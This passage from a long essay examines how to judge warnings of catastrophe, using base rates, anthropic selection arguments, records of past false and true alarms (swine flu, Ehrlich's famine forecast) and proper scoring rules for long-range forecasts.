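| Since 1900 | 2 in 126 years | 1.6% | 33% |

The longest period has the most cases but the least complete records. Starting in 1500 improves the records but groups wars fought with muskets with wars fought with bombers. Starting in 1900 limits the cases to wars between industrial armies, which best match a future war. But the Second World War grew partly out of the First, so the two are hardly independent, and anyone who chooses 1900 today already knows that the period begins shortly before both. A period starting in 1946 would include no such wars.

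Two people could therefore agree on every fact of military history and still start from estimates of 4% and 33%, because they chose different reference classes. Choosing a class because it gives the highest number is alarmist, and choosing the lowest for comfort is the same mistake. An honest speaker gives the range, says which class fits the case best, and explains why.

Even the unit of counting is open to dispute. A commenter on *Can a war cause human extinction*, a forum post, objected to treating years as independent, because major wars last for years and one bad year makes the next more likely. Whole wars are closer to independent. Steinhardt considers measuring time by economic growth instead. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous nineteen centuries. If catastrophes kept pace with growth, each decade should now bring many more of them, but Steinhardt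 doesn't see that increase in the data.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear weapons used in war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki, which had its 81st anniversary on 9 August 2026 (ABC News, *Nagasaki marks 81 years since atomic bomb*, 2026). The frequency over those years is zero, but that doesn't mean the chance next year is zero too.

Forecasters often deal with this by using Laplace's rule of succession, which Sevilla and Erdil, in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, call an invaluable tool for estimating base rates. The rule begins from a uniform prior, which treats every yearly probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before anyone looks at the record. After s events in n years, the chance of an event in the next year is

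(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event in the next year as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where s is the number of events in the past n years. With no events in 81 years, the estimate is 1/83, or about 1.2%. This rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats all probabilities as equally likely. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. The formula is then (s + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1), and the estimate is 0.5/82, or about 0.6%.

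Statisticians use both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior to express ignorance, yet the uniform prior gives a yearly risk twice as high. The choice would hardly matter with plenty of data. Forty events in 81 years, for example, would give a yearly risk of 49.4% under either prior. But 81 years without an event have a 92% chance if the yearly risk is 0.1% and a 44% chance if it is 1%, so the record is only about twice as likely under the lower risk. Over the next century, allowing for uncertainty about the yearly risk, the uniform prior gives a 55% chance of at least one use and the Jeffreys prior gives 33%.

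Other choices matter as much. Counting 1945 itself gives one event in 82 years, and the uniform prior then gives 2/84, or 2.4%. Sevilla and Erdil also warn against applying the rule naively to periods of time, because the result depends on how finely they are divided. After one year without an event, the rule gives a one-in-three chance of an event in the next year if the unit is a year, and about one in two if it is a day. After 81 years without an event, the difference almost disappears.

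The calculation leaves out everything known about nuclear weapons, including the crises in which governments came close to using them. It would give the same 1.2% for an alien landing if observers had watched for one since 1945. It also covers the use of a single weapon, a much milder event than the nuclear war in most warnings. A figure of around 1% a year is a reasonable starting point for thinking about nuclear use, but it is too crude to quote as a finding.

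### Catastrophes that leave no one to count them

A record with no catastrophes could also mislead because people cannot find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this observation selection effect makes the worst natural disasters look rarer than they are.

Their simplest example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Picture 2,000 planets like the Earth. The eruption happens on 1,000 of them, and people survive on 100 of those. On the other 1,000 nothing happens. So on the 1,100 planets where anyone is left to study the rocks, 100, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of one in two is 5.5 times as high. In general, if the eruption has probability P and people survive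 it with probability Q, then

share of inhabited planets with an eruption = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If nobody could survive a supervolcanic eruption, every inhabited planet would have no trace of one in its past, however common such eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on such a record deserve no confidence. They say the problem affects estimates of how often asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars occur, to the extent that scientists base those estimates on traces on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere, such as stars exploding in other galaxies, reduces the problem.

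Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to get around the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). If events that destroy whole planets were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would seldom last long enough for observers to evolve. The Earth formed fairly late, so they inferred that such events happen less than once in a billion years.

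The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the selection argument uses only half the evidence. For any given level of risk, survivors will tend to find too few eruptions in their past. But long survival is itself more likely where the risk is low, and the two effects cancel. Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. If the chance of an eruption in each period is p, the probability of that history, including their survival, is proportional to

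p × (1 − p)¹⁰ × Q

Q does not depend on p, so it does not affect which value of p best fits the history. The history is about 72 times as likely if p is one in 11 as if p is one in two. The people should therefore believe the frequency they observe.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, whose existence never depended on the Earth's volcanoes, studying the same rocks. The Martian would reach the ordinary estimate, and a human with the same evidence about eruptions has no reason to reach a different one.

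An earlier forum post by Toby Crisford, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes the point with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. A player who plans to keep the same gun for a second round has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about one in 1,000. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, switching would be as sensible as keeping the same gun.

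Crisford could defend the selection effect only by assuming that many planets have inhabitants and that people should compare themselves solely with observers at the same point in their own planet's history, and the second assumption is hard to justify. Commenting on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a post about Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden also doubted that any significant effect remains. A comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes an empirical objection, pointing out that scientists know of few, if any, near misses for total extinction. If eruptions or impacts large enough to cause extinction were common, one would expect many that fell just short.

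### How high natural extinction risk can be

For human extinction from natural causes, the dispute changes the numbers less than one might expect. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the rate of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At 0.000069 a year, or about 1 in 14,000, it is

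e^(−0.000069 × 200,000) ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as an almost certain upper limit. If they rule out only those rates that would give our species less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long, the limit falls to 1 in 87,000. Starting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three limits come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

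They tested these limits against four models of how long a species needs before it can study its own past. In the simplest model, selection raised the limits by less than a factor of two. It raised them much more only in models where science almost never arrives early, which they thought implausible. Thomas thinks even this correction is a mistake, so on his view the original limits hold. The limits also fit the estimates they cite for mammal species, which go extinct at a rate of at most about two per million years, and the survival of *Homo erectus* for over 1.7 million years.

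A warning that gave natural causes a 5% chance of ending humanity this century would put the risk at seven times the most generous limit. But the limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. They don't cover nuclear war, because 200,000 years of human survival reveal little about weapons invented in 1945. *Extinction of the human species* adds that further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. If, as an illustration, one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk in that year alone was more than four times the highest limit for natural causes.

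### When to overrule the record

A base rate reflects past causes, so it becomes a poor guide when those causes change. Fossils suggest that a typical species has about a one-in-a-million chance of going extinct each year. At that rate, about 4% of mammal species should have disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Steinhardt puts the actual loss at about 34%. Humans had spread into Australia and the Americas, where more than half of the larger species died out, compared with 5% in southern Africa, where mammals had evolved alongside humans. The changing climate probably added to the losses. The arrival of a new predator doesn't explain them by itself, because most new predators starve when their prey becomes scarce, whereas humans could eat something else and keep hunting.

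Direct measurement can replace a base rate. Once astronomers had tracked asteroid 2024 YR4, it no longer mattered how often asteroids of that size hit the Earth. The ozone warning required more argument, because in 1984 the historical rate of ozone holes was zero. But CFCs were new to the upper atmosphere, and laboratory work already supported the chemistry. When conditions lie outside the historical record and scientists have tested the mechanism separately from the forecast, there is good reason to set a probability far from the base rate.

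If the mechanism is only plausible, the estimate should stay closer to the base rate. Steinhardt starts with the 5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity in 25 years and adds 10 percentage points for artificial intelligence, partly because AI systems can copy themselves and coordinate, abilities shared by some past causes of catastrophe. The 5% is extrapolated from history, while the additional 10 points are a personal judgement. Steinhardt gives the two figures separately, so a reader can accept one and dispute the other.

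Knowing what causes catastrophes can also justify lowering a base rate. None of the 17 sudden catastrophes began after 1945, but that alone is weak evidence that the world has become safer, because at a rate of 2.1% a year there is an 18% chance of having none in 81 years. The decline in famines is better evidence, because improvements in food production and storage plausibly explain it. Steinhardt's wider list has nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second. Wars also declined, but Steinhardt attributes that mainly to American dominance, which may not last.

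Readers can test a warning by asking how much its cause would have to change to produce the claimed risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do this for natural disease. Anyone who puts its chance of ending humanity above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14 times, or 870 times if the lowest limit on the past risk is right. Air travel spreads infections faster than ships or caravans did, but earlier generations had no vaccines or antibiotics. Anyone giving such a warning would have to explain why faster travel raises the risk so much more than modern medicine lowers it.

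## How past warnings have turned out

The base rates so far count disasters, but we can also count warnings and see how many came true. People who doubt a new warning often do this informally, by pointing out that earlier predictions of disaster were wrong. How much that proves depends on which earlier warnings they have in mind, and researchers who counted systematically reached almost opposite results.

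In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck found 79 forecasts that climate change would cause a catastrophe, the earliest from 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates in 48 of them had passed, and all 48 were wrong, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of acting against a danger that was minor or did not exist. They agreed with the critics in only four.

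### Why the counts differ

Neither study measures how often warnings are false. Rode and Fischbeck chose forecasts of an apocalypse. No apocalypse has happened, so every forecast whose date had passed was bound to have failed. Their list would not include a correct forecast of a deadly heatwave. They acknowledge that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure".

Only human extinction would leave nobody to record it. A famine or the "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" that Prince Charles repeatedly warned of would leave plenty of witnesses, so its absence is evidence against the people who predicted it.

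The sample also over-represents forecasts of catastrophe within a few decades. Only 11 of the 79 forecasts date from before 2000. Even if all 11 had expired by the end of 2020, at least 37 of the later ones had too, so those 37 must have covered about twenty years at most. A forecast made in 2005 about the year 2100 can't count as a failure until 2101.

As with the boy's warnings about the wolf, the 48 failures count heavily only against forecasters who sounded sure. If each had put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, and the forecasts were independent, the chance of 48 failures in a row would be

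0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38

which is nothing remarkable. But about 43% of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. If the same share holds for the expired ones, about 20 people or groups stated a date flatly and were wrong. That is a serious record of overstated certainty. It says much less about those who hedged, though "mentioned uncertainty" could cover anything from a stated probability to the word "around".

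Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years ahead on average, and later ones put it 21 years ahead. That looks suspicious, because twenty years is near enough to frighten people but far enough away that few will check whether the forecast came true. It is no more than a hint, though, because there were only 11 early forecasts and different people made many of the later ones.

Hansen and Tickner's sample has a different bias. They searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and most of their cases came from a few books and reports by critics of regulation. One of these, a review of "unfounded health scares" from the American Council on Science and Health, supplied or supported 28 of the 88. So the study tests how often an accusation of overreaction holds up. The results were:

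| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The 28 real risks include the destruction of the ozone layer and global warming. Critics had listed both as scares, which shows that people who call a warning alarmist can exaggerate too.

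The figure of four, on the other hand, depends on a strict definition. Hansen and Tickner count a warning as a false alarm only if it led to regulation and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger was not real. This excludes the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) causes autism, because no government stopped the vaccinations. That scare began in 1998 with a study of 12 children. Large studies found no link, and ten of the original study's twelve authors later withdrew their support for its findings. Anyone judging warnings instead of regulations would therefore count it as a false alarm.

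The second condition leaves about a third of the cases open, some perhaps for good. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed just one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". They left mobile phones undecided because few studies had followed people for more than ten years. The magazine Skeptic has since argued that reputable research finds no causal link between phones and cancer. If every undecided case and every unregulated alarm turned out to be false, the total would be

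4 + 32 + 11 = 47

or 53% of the 88, compared with the published 5%. The true share must be lower than 53%, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

The 28 risks classed as real are also open to dispute. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticized an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), for calling highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as causes. If Cox is right, the method would have found few false alarms however many there were. Hansen and Tickner accept that the sorting is partly subjective, and they published the full list so that others could repeat the sorting.

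Popular lists of failed predictions are less rigorous than either study. *John 'Halloween' Holdren Remembered (exaggeration, failed prognostications should not be forgotten)* (2026), a post on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, recalls the physicist John Holdren's statement that "it is possible" that climate-induced famines could kill as many as a billion people before 2020. The post treats this as a failed forecast, but the absence of such famines can't refute a claim that they were possible. Holdren's wording still deserves criticism, since many people take "possible" to mean a chance of about one in two.

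*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes an overpopulation forecast that could be added to such lists now that its date has passed, last month. The scientists had fitted a curve to past population growth, and the curve reached infinity on that date. They almost certainly did not expect an infinite population, so the curve is better evidence that the growth trend had to stop than that the world would end.

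### A list drawn up in advance

A fairer count would use warnings chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came close to this by using 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had described in a 1977 book. With about thirty more years of evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to a review in *Resources* of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

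That makes 42% false, far from both 100% and 5%. The sample is too small to distinguish an actual false-alarm rate of 30% from one of 55%, and the verdicts depend on who is judging. For example, in 1959 American officials warned that some cranberries carried traces of a weedkiller that might cause cancer. The review counts this as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner put it among the undecided cases.

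Mazur also looked for early signs that separated true warnings from mistaken ones. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Isolated warnings also proved true more often than those that appeared when other health scares were already in the news. The amount of hype made no difference, so a loud campaign is not a reason to dismiss a warning. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT had neither good sign, because she wrote as a journalist and a citizen when other chemical scares were fresh in people's minds, but it was largely right about wildlife.

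Mazur's figures suggest giving a new warning about a health hazard roughly even odds of being right, then adjusting for the source. They are a poor guide to warnings about the end of civilisation, because none of the 31 was about anything like it.

### The swine flu that didn't come back

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. As far as scientists knew, every new strain had caused a major epidemic. In the 1957 epidemic, much of the vaccine had come too late, and about 70,000 Americans had died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

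Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when the Center for Disease Control suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. The syndrome affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The programme cost more than $200 million, nearly half of it because of lawsuits.

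The fear had reasonable grounds, but some of the supporting arguments were weak. One was a theory that epidemics came every eleven years, as in 1946, 1957 and 1968. That put the next one in 1979, two or three years after the one officials feared. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms and the other two had none. A member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu returned, but the committee never properly discussed this. Ford's experts gave him a unanimous vote. The clearest fault was overstated certainty, since the president and the public saw more agreement than there was.

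Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. They are similarly lenient about the other three false alarms. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and nobody could have known in 1977 that the mechanism did not apply to people. In 1968, American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Southern corn leaf blight returned in 1971, as the Department of Agriculture had predicted, but it did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. Hansen and Tickner favour precaution and may be too forgiving. If they are right, though, the four warnings were false alarms but not clearly alarmist.

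### Paul Ehrlich's famine

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, gave his best-known warning in *The Population Bomb*, published in May 1968. The book began, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," and predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" despite any crash programmes started at the time. *Earth Read-Out* (1969), a review in the underground newspaper *Fifth Estate*, quotes this original wording. Later printings changed the date to "the 1970s and 1980s". *False Prophets of Doom*, an essay written after Ehrlich's death, wrongly attributes the later wording to the first edition, which gives his prediction an extra ten years to come true.

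Ehrlich's warning is unusually easy to check because he named the event, a minimum number of deaths and a decade, attached no condition and expressed no doubt. Famines in the 1970s, including those in Ethiopia and Bangladesh, killed millions of people at most. Ehrlich also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, but the rate fell. He had made similar claims in *New Scientist* in December 1967, including that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980", according to a summary on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap. India's population grew by more than 150 million in that time without a famine near the scale he predicted.

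According to the same summary, Ehrlich later admitted that he had underestimated the green revolution, the spread of new high-yielding crops, but he also gave falling birth rates part of the credit for averting the famines. The common defence that people's actions averted the harm fails here, because Ehrlich had written that no programme could prevent the famines of the 1970s. Lower birth rates also could not have saved much food in time, because any child whose birth was avoided after 1968 would have been eleven at most when the decade ended.

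It is fair to judge Ehrlich only by what he could have known in 1968. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, and India had just come through two failed monsoons with the help of American grain. A warning that a large famine was a serious possibility would have fitted that evidence.

But some of the faults were visible at the time. A forecast of at least 200 million deaths, over 5% of humanity and several times the toll of any famine on record, needed far more support than a few bad harvests. Anyone who declares that no programme can work also has to know what the programmes are doing. In March 1968, two months before the book came out, the head of the American government's aid agency was already speaking of a "green revolution" after record harvests from the new crops. Nobody, including Ehrlich, could be sure whether yields would keep rising. His book had a closing chapter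 called "What If I'm Wrong?", but the opening sentences, which are the ones people remember, express no such doubt.

Ehrlich kept predicting environmental collapse and described some of his predictions as having "near certainty", according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*. Repeated failures at that level of confidence are a good reason to discount Ehrlich's next forecast, but a much weaker reason to discount someone else's, especially if it rests on different evidence and gives a low probability.

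### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists, unlike Ehrlich, tend to understate their warnings, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a dull one. Conventional statistical tests reinforce this habit, because they guard much more strictly against finding an effect that isn't there than against missing a real one. Brysse and colleagues don't think fear of political attack fully explains the habit. Many geologists resisted the theory that an impact from space had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no government policy depended on it.

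In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. In 2007 the panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. That range left out any further acceleration in the flow of polar ice, because the available models could not reproduce changes that scientists had already observed. The report stated this omission openly, but a reader who saw only "59 centimetres" would have taken it as the upper limit for total sea level rise. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

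Brysse and colleagues also describe a case in which scientists were criticized for raising the alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a major ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, because its aircraft had found high levels of the chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the icy clouds needed for a hole did not form, and no hole appeared. *The Washington Times* called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic". A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In the unusually cold winter of 2010 to 2011, the Arctic did lose ozone on a scale comparable to some years in the Antarctic.

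Gavin Schmidt found these examples "weak tea". He thought they showed scientists preferring numbers to qualitative judgements and sometimes forgetting to state their conditions, rather than fearing drama. He pointed to scientists who had readily made dramatic predictions. Some extended a curve to predict the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s, and others predicted imminent global cooling in 2008. Schmidt and other critics rejected both predictions because the physics was poor. He added that the theory that scientists are reticent is hard to disprove, because reticent scientists would not admit it.

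In the comments on Schmidt's article, a fellow scientist signing as "stefan" replied that the scientists who predicted an ice-free Arctic were exceptions. He wrote that anyone who takes a bold position risks ridicule from colleagues, and that a panel writing by consensus will move towards what most of its members can accept. Brysse and colleagues also suspect that the bias towards caution is stronger in groups than in individuals. If so, both sides can be right, because Schmidt's bold forecasters mostly spoke for themselves, while the cautious sea-level range came from a panel.

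The evidence for a general tendency to underestimate is weaker than Brysse and colleagues suggest. They counted carbon dioxide emissions as underestimated because emissions were following the highest of the IPCC's 1999 scenarios, but emissions have since fallen well short of the highest paths. Global temperature projections show no clear bias in either direction, since four of the 17 old projections that Hausfather's group tested ran too warm and three ran too cool. The underestimate is clearest for ice, where the models left out a process that nobody could yet calculate. So when a panel gives a reassuring range, it is worth checking what the panel left out and whether it treated the omission as zero.

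### Who speaks up, and who gets heard

In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants to test whether fear of looking foolish keeps people quiet more generally, which interviews with climate scientists can't show. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a deadly new virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 5.25 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if they had to give their names.

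A further study separated the effect of low probability from that of low stakes. Some participants imagined warning of a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined warning of one with a 99% chance of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same (one million and 990,000), but those warning of the unlikely storm were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous. They expected to be wrong and to be blamed for it. Local politicians in the United States and artificial intelligence researchers showed the same pattern with risks from their own fields.

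Caviola and colleagues found that people judged a warning to be less justified when the danger did not appear than when it did, even though the warner had the same information in both cases. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake.

The choices were imaginary and the effects were modest. Participants in the virus study were, on average, more willing than not to warn, even when they had to give their names. The studies don't show that real warnings are too weak, and they may help explain why some are too strong. If a moderate expert who sees a 5% risk keeps quiet and a colleague who sees a 90% risk speaks up, the public hears only the 90% estimate. Participants were also more willing to warn once others had done so, which leaves the first warning to whoever is most certain or least worried about looking foolish.

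Forecasts of climate catastrophe get less publicity when they mention uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck found that these forecasts had fewer online search results. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. They suggest that the media may be "anti-uncertainty" and not "anti-science". Fame could also produce this pattern, because a famous person such as a prince gets headlines whether or not he mentions uncertainty.

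Ehrlich gained from being emphatic. The public ignored *The Population Bomb* at first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. It later sold more than two million copies, and he appeared over twenty times on *The Tonight Show*, then America's leading late-night programme, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. The failure of his forecast did him little harm. Forty years after publication, Ehrlich and his wife Anne still thought the book was useful "despite its flaws", as quoted by the Environment & Society Portal. After his death, a tribute in a leading American scientific journal called him a "visionary". Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that his vision included American helicopters and surgical instruments for a campaign of forced sterilisation in India.

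Companies can also profit from playing down risks. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists, media experts and politicians in advance to deny any risk from their products, whether or not it was real. They suggest this may be one reason the lists of supposed false alarms are so long. Selective quotation also makes warnings look alarmist. Critics often quote the climate scientist Stephen Schneider as saying that scientists must "offer up scary scenarios". In the full passage, Schneider described a conflict between being effective and being honest, and ended, "I hope that means being both."

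This evidence doesn't support applying the same correction to every warning. A bestselling author who confidently predicts the date of a catastrophe has reasons to overstate the danger, a consensus panel has reasons to understate it, and a manufacturer has reasons to call both of them alarmist. In another of the ten studies, people blamed a warner less for a false alarm if the warner had said from the start that the danger was unlikely. But if Rode and Fischbeck are right about publicity, a warner who is accurate about the low odds will reach fewer people.

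## Scoring people who make long-range forecasts

Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast is easy to mark as wrong because he stated it as a certainty. Someone who had given the famine a 20% chance would have been neither right nor wrong, whatever happened. Judging that person takes many forecasts and a scoring rule, a formula that grades stated probabilities against outcomes.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

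The most common rule is the Brier score. If f is the stated probability, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(f − x)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score squares the gap between f and x so that forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that a disaster has a 10% chance. If the penalty were simply the distance between f and x, saying 10% would bring an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while saying 0% would bring only 0.10, so the forecaster would do best by denying the danger altogether. With the Brier score, saying 0% still brings an average penalty of 0.10, but saying 10% brings 0.09, the lowest of any answer.

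Over many forecasts, the average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − x̄ₖ)²
uncertainty = x̄(1 − x̄)
resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(x̄ₖ − x̄)²

N is the number of forecasts, and nₖ is the number of times the forecaster stated the probability fₖ. x̄ₖ is the fraction of events with that stated probability that happened, and x̄ is the base rate for all the events.

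In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has no calibration error and no resolution, so the score is just the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A second forecaster, who says "60%" on four days in ten and "10%" on the others, is also perfectly calibrated but has a resolution of 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, which lowers the score to 0.15.

The uncertainty term in a Brier score depends only on the events, and it is tiny for rare ones. If a kind of disaster happens in 1% of cases, a person who always says "0%" scores 0.01, which looks excellent but takes no skill. A Brier score therefore means little unless it can be compared with the scores of other people, or of a simple formula, on the same questions.

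The logarithmic score is also proper. The penalty is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. The two rules treat a 1% forecast and a 10% forecast as follows:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The Brier score can't go above 1, so after a disaster it hardly separates people who thought the event unlikely from people who thought it almost impossible. A forecast of 0.01% scores 0.9998, barely worse than the 0.9801 for a forecast of 1%. The log score separates these forecasts more clearly, at 9.21 and 4.61, because its penalty rises by 2.30 each time the stated probability falls tenfold.

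This difference affects which mistakes a forecaster has reason to avoid. Stating f when the true chance is p adds (f − p)² to the average Brier score, so calling a 1% danger 0.1% brings the same penalty as calling an even chance 50.9%. Under the log score, the penalty for the first mistake is about 87 times as large as the penalty for the second. The log score better reflects the consequences of these mistakes, because a government that prepares for a tenth of the real danger could lose many lives, while nobody would act differently on 50.9% than on 50%. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recommend the log score for extreme risks. However, it gives a forecaster who wrongly says "0%" an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset.

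### Thirty-two catastrophes that don't happen

No scoring rule helps much when there is almost nothing to score. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of catastrophes a 1% chance, another gives each a 10% chance, and none of them happens. Each quiet outcome is 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1 times as likely if the first forecaster is right. To favour that forecaster by 20 to 1 takes 32 independent non-events:

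(0.99/0.90)³² ≈ 21

A single catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by ten to one and offset the evidence from about 24 of the non-events. The log score contains the same information, because the difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of this ratio.

Thirty-two consecutive 25-year forecasts would take 800 years. Asking about 32 different dangers at once would be quicker, but wars, famines and epidemics often occur together, so the outcomes would not be independent. Lower probabilities require more forecasts. Distinguishing a forecaster who says 0.1% from one who says 1% takes about 330 forecasts in which the event does not happen.

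Long quiet periods also tempt forecasters to understate the risk. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on average, but a reputation can depend on who did best on one famous question. If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, then 19 times out of 20 a forecaster who says "0%" will score better than one who honestly says "5%".

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback comes slowly and good short-range substitutes for the long-range questions are hard to find. Researchers can then either go back to old forecasts whose dates have passed, or score people on short-range questions and hope that the skill carries over to distant ones.

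### Muehlhauser's search for old forecasts

For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose staff make long-range forecasts about their own grants, looked for large collections of old forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The existing studies disappointed him, so he commissioned a new one, which also disappointed him.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was exact enough to grade, and it was a little too high. But even exact forecasts can be hard to check. For another from 1980, that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, the researchers found two sources, neither with a figure for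 that year.

Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time did well if they were 50% sure of each one and very badly if they were 90% sure, but we can seldom tell from the old documents how sure they were. There was also rarely a baseline to compare the results with, such as a poll of educated people or an extension of the trend. Without one, a forecaster can score well by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion.

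Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises had ever checked the forecasts, and some exercises that did plan a check used scoring rules that were not proper. Where one method did seem to beat another, the studies couldn't show why, because few had been designed as experiments. Finally, he worried that results from one kind of question might not apply to another. Tournament questions have exact wording and usually a base rate, while the questions a foundation faces when deciding on a grant often have neither.

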